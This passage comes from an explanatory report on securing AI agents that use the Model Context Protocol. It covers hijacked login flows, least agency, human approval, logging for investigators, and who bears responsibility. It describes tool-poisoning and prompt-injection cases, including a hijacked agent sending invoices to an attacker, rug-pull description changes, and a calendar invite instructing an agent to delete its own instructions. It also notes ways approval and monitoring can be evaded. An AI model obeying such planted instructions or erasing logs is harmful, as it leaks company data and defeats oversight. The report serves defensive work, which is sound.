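4. The client still believes it is dealing with the attacker's system, so it sends the code there. The attacker can exchange the code for a token.

An honest login system can now include its identity in the response that carries the code. The client must compare this identity with the one it recorded at the start, and stop if they differ. The check works only if the honest system includes its identity, which some don't yet do. The protocol's maintainers expect a future version to require clients to reject responses without it.

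Another change requires a client to keep the credentials from each login system separate. The remaining four are mostly practical and cover how clients find the right login system, describe what kind of application they are, renew access during long tasks, and keep earlier scopes when they request more. The last two help agents that work for hours, but may also let a hijacked agent keep its access for longer.

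### How much an agent should do without asking

Microsoft recommends limiting both what an agent can do at all ("least privilege") and what it can do without approval ("least agency"). For example, a finance agent might keep its access to invoices but need approval before sending financial data to another company.

The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners is stricter. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out most work with invoices or customer records. A month later, the NSA's own paper gave advice for organisations using MCP in "high-stakes or production environments". It recommended local servers for private data, to reduce the risk of leaks. The two documents are compatible if the first describes what the agencies would prefer and the second is for organisations that use agents for sensitive work anyway. A company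 that uses a local server should also run it in a sandbox, as the NSA advises.

Human approval is the usual way to limit an agent's independence, and it can work well for rare actions whose effects are easy to see. For example, the owner of a code repository may seldom need an agent to post private material in public. The owner can read the text before the agent posts it, and a careful reader would probably notice if it included a salary.

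Approval gets weaker as requests become more frequent. Suppose one call in 10,000 is part of a theft, and checking a call properly takes ten seconds. Staff would spend nearly 28 hours checking calls for each theft they prevented, and few people would stay attentive for that long. If the agent asked only before sending data outside the company, and one call in 50 did this, the checking would take about 33 minutes. The post on tool hints quotes a proposal that could reduce the checking further, in which software would block or ask about possible leaks only after the agent had read untrusted content.

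The company must decide in advance which actions need approval, as the joint guidance recommends, because a hijacked agent might not ask for it. The guidance also suggests having several agents approve moderate-risk actions. This protects less well if the agents use the same model, because the same text may hijack all of them.

A request for approval must also show what will happen. MCP's security guidance already requires clients to display the full command when they offer to install a local server with one click. The same standard would have helped in the WhatsApp demonstration, where the confirmation box showed only part of the message. However, a complete request can be long, and an employee waiting for an answer may not read a summary of thirty invoices.

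### What an investigator needs after a theft

A log of tool calls may not reveal an attack. In the invoice scenario, it would show only permitted actions. The joint guidance describes a similar case where an attacker takes over a tool used by a purchasing agent. The agent carries out every action under its own trusted identity, so the logs look legitimate and the company takes longer to discover the attack.

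To work out what happened, an investigator needs four kinds of record:

- the tool descriptions the model received at the time, because the server may have restored the harmless version since
- the emails, documents and tool results the model read
- the full arguments of each call, and the account that made it
- an identifier that links all of these to the data that left

The NSA found that many MCP servers and clients keep minimal logs or none. It recommends recording the exact arguments, the identities involved and, where possible, a hash of each result. A hash can confirm that a saved email is the one the agent read, but it can't recover an email the attacker has deleted, so the company also needs to keep the text itself, at least for a while. This makes the log large, and the confidential data in it will need its own protection.

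The July 2026 revision makes the records easier to link by standardising the names of the fields that carry a trace, an identifier that programs pass along with a request. The host can create a trace when the analyst asks a question, and the client, the server and any system the server calls can include it in their logs. An investigator can then search for that identifier and find the whole sequence. This works only if every program passes on and logs the identifier. A malicious server could leave it out when contacting the attacker, and the trace would end there, though the company would still know what it had sent to that server.

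An attacker may also try to remove the evidence. Proofpoint gives the example of a calendar invitation that includes a command to delete its own instructions. The joint guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete logs.

Good records can also help a company notice a theft sooner. OWASP's *MCP06:2025* (2025), the prompt injection entry in its list of MCP risks, suggests looking for an agent that unexpectedly uses a sensitive tool after reading a new outside document. Microsoft suggests alerts for new destinations, extra arguments and unusual database queries. In the invoice scenario, the destination was familiar, but the extra argument and the request for thirty invoices could both have triggered an alert.

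After an alert, OWASP recommends pausing the agent's tools, removing the suspect document from the search index and replacing any credentials that may have leaked. If the document stays in the index, the agent might retrieve it again for the next question. OWASP also proposes rejecting text with words such as "delete" or "export" unless a person has reviewed it, which is less practical because it would hold up a lot of ordinary business email. The OWASP entry looks unfinished, since its list of references contains only the placeholder "abc".

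OWASP released a separate Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025. Microsoft classifies the invoice scenario under two of the list's categories, tool misuse and weaknesses in the agent's supply chain. Such lists give companies a common vocabulary and useful questions, but they don't measure how well any control works.

### Who should be responsible?

The protocol's maintainers place much of the responsibility on developers. The main Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification includes the principle that hosts must obtain a user's consent before calling any tool, but adds that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". MCP cannot enforce consent because a server receives the same kind of request whether or not a person approved it.

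The principle is also not formally binding, because the specification gives "must" that force only in capital letters, and here it is in lower case. The page on tools uses capitals, but states only that a person SHOULD be able to refuse a call. Yao and colleagues found that many hosts leave this step out by default.

The MCP authorisation specification includes rules on tokens that are binding for anyone who follows it. Some critics overlook these rules and overstate the gaps in MCP's security requirements. Mohiuddin writes in a proposal for internet standards that the MCP specification contains no binding security requirements. Akamai, a security and cloud company, argues that the July revision leaves developers "entirely" responsible for building critical security boundaries.

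The maintainers also have more influence than the statement about enforcement suggests. They publish the official software kits, so a safer default in those kits could reach many products, although they couldn't force every developer to keep it. They also run a set of tests for the kits, and a new feature can't become a final part of the standard until it has a matching test.

Sohail's measurements give some support to this approach. The platform Smithery puts its customers' servers behind a shared login. Of the 56 servers reached there, 53 required authentication and none was open. Of the 20 hosted elsewhere, ten required it and seven were open. More careful developers may have chosen Smithery, so the platform may not explain the whole difference. Safer defaults can also break legitimate uses, which was one argument in the dispute with OX Security for leaving MCP's method of starting local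 servers unchanged. That is a good reason to let developers turn a protection off, but it may not justify having it off by default.

Model makers can train their models to resist planted instructions, but they can't know who in a particular company is allowed to see the payroll. Server authors can offer narrow permissions, check tokens and mark text from outsiders. They have little control over what an agent does with that text once it leaves the server.

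The host's developer is in a better position, because the host receives the tool descriptions and can check each call before sending it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues call the host the last point at which software can intervene before a tool runs. Their study assigns each of 49 attacks to the earliest part of the system with enough information and authority to prevent it. They also compared 13 existing defences by what each is designed to do, not how well it performs. They judged that 11 could address tool poisoning but only one could address an attacker who intercepts messages on the network, which suggests that developers have concentrated on some attacks and neglected others.

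Rostamzadeh and colleagues say the registry should act first against a rug pull, and the host second. A registry can reject a server that looks malicious when its author submits it, but it may never receive a description that a remote server changes later. The host always receives the new description before the model does, so it is the better place to require a review.

Microsoft attributes the invoice attack to the trust boundary that outside tools create, but the attack also depends on settings that let a changed tool description take effect without new approval. Microsoft controls the product's defaults, so it shares responsibility for the missing approval step even though it didn't write the malicious description.

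The company that deploys the agent still has duties that nobody else can take on. It chooses which systems to connect, and only it knows which data each recipient may have. The joint guidance advises companies to set out in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. But a company can use only the controls its products offer. If a host can't hold back a changed description, the company has to add a gateway, choose a different host, or keep that agent away from data whose loss would cause serious harm.
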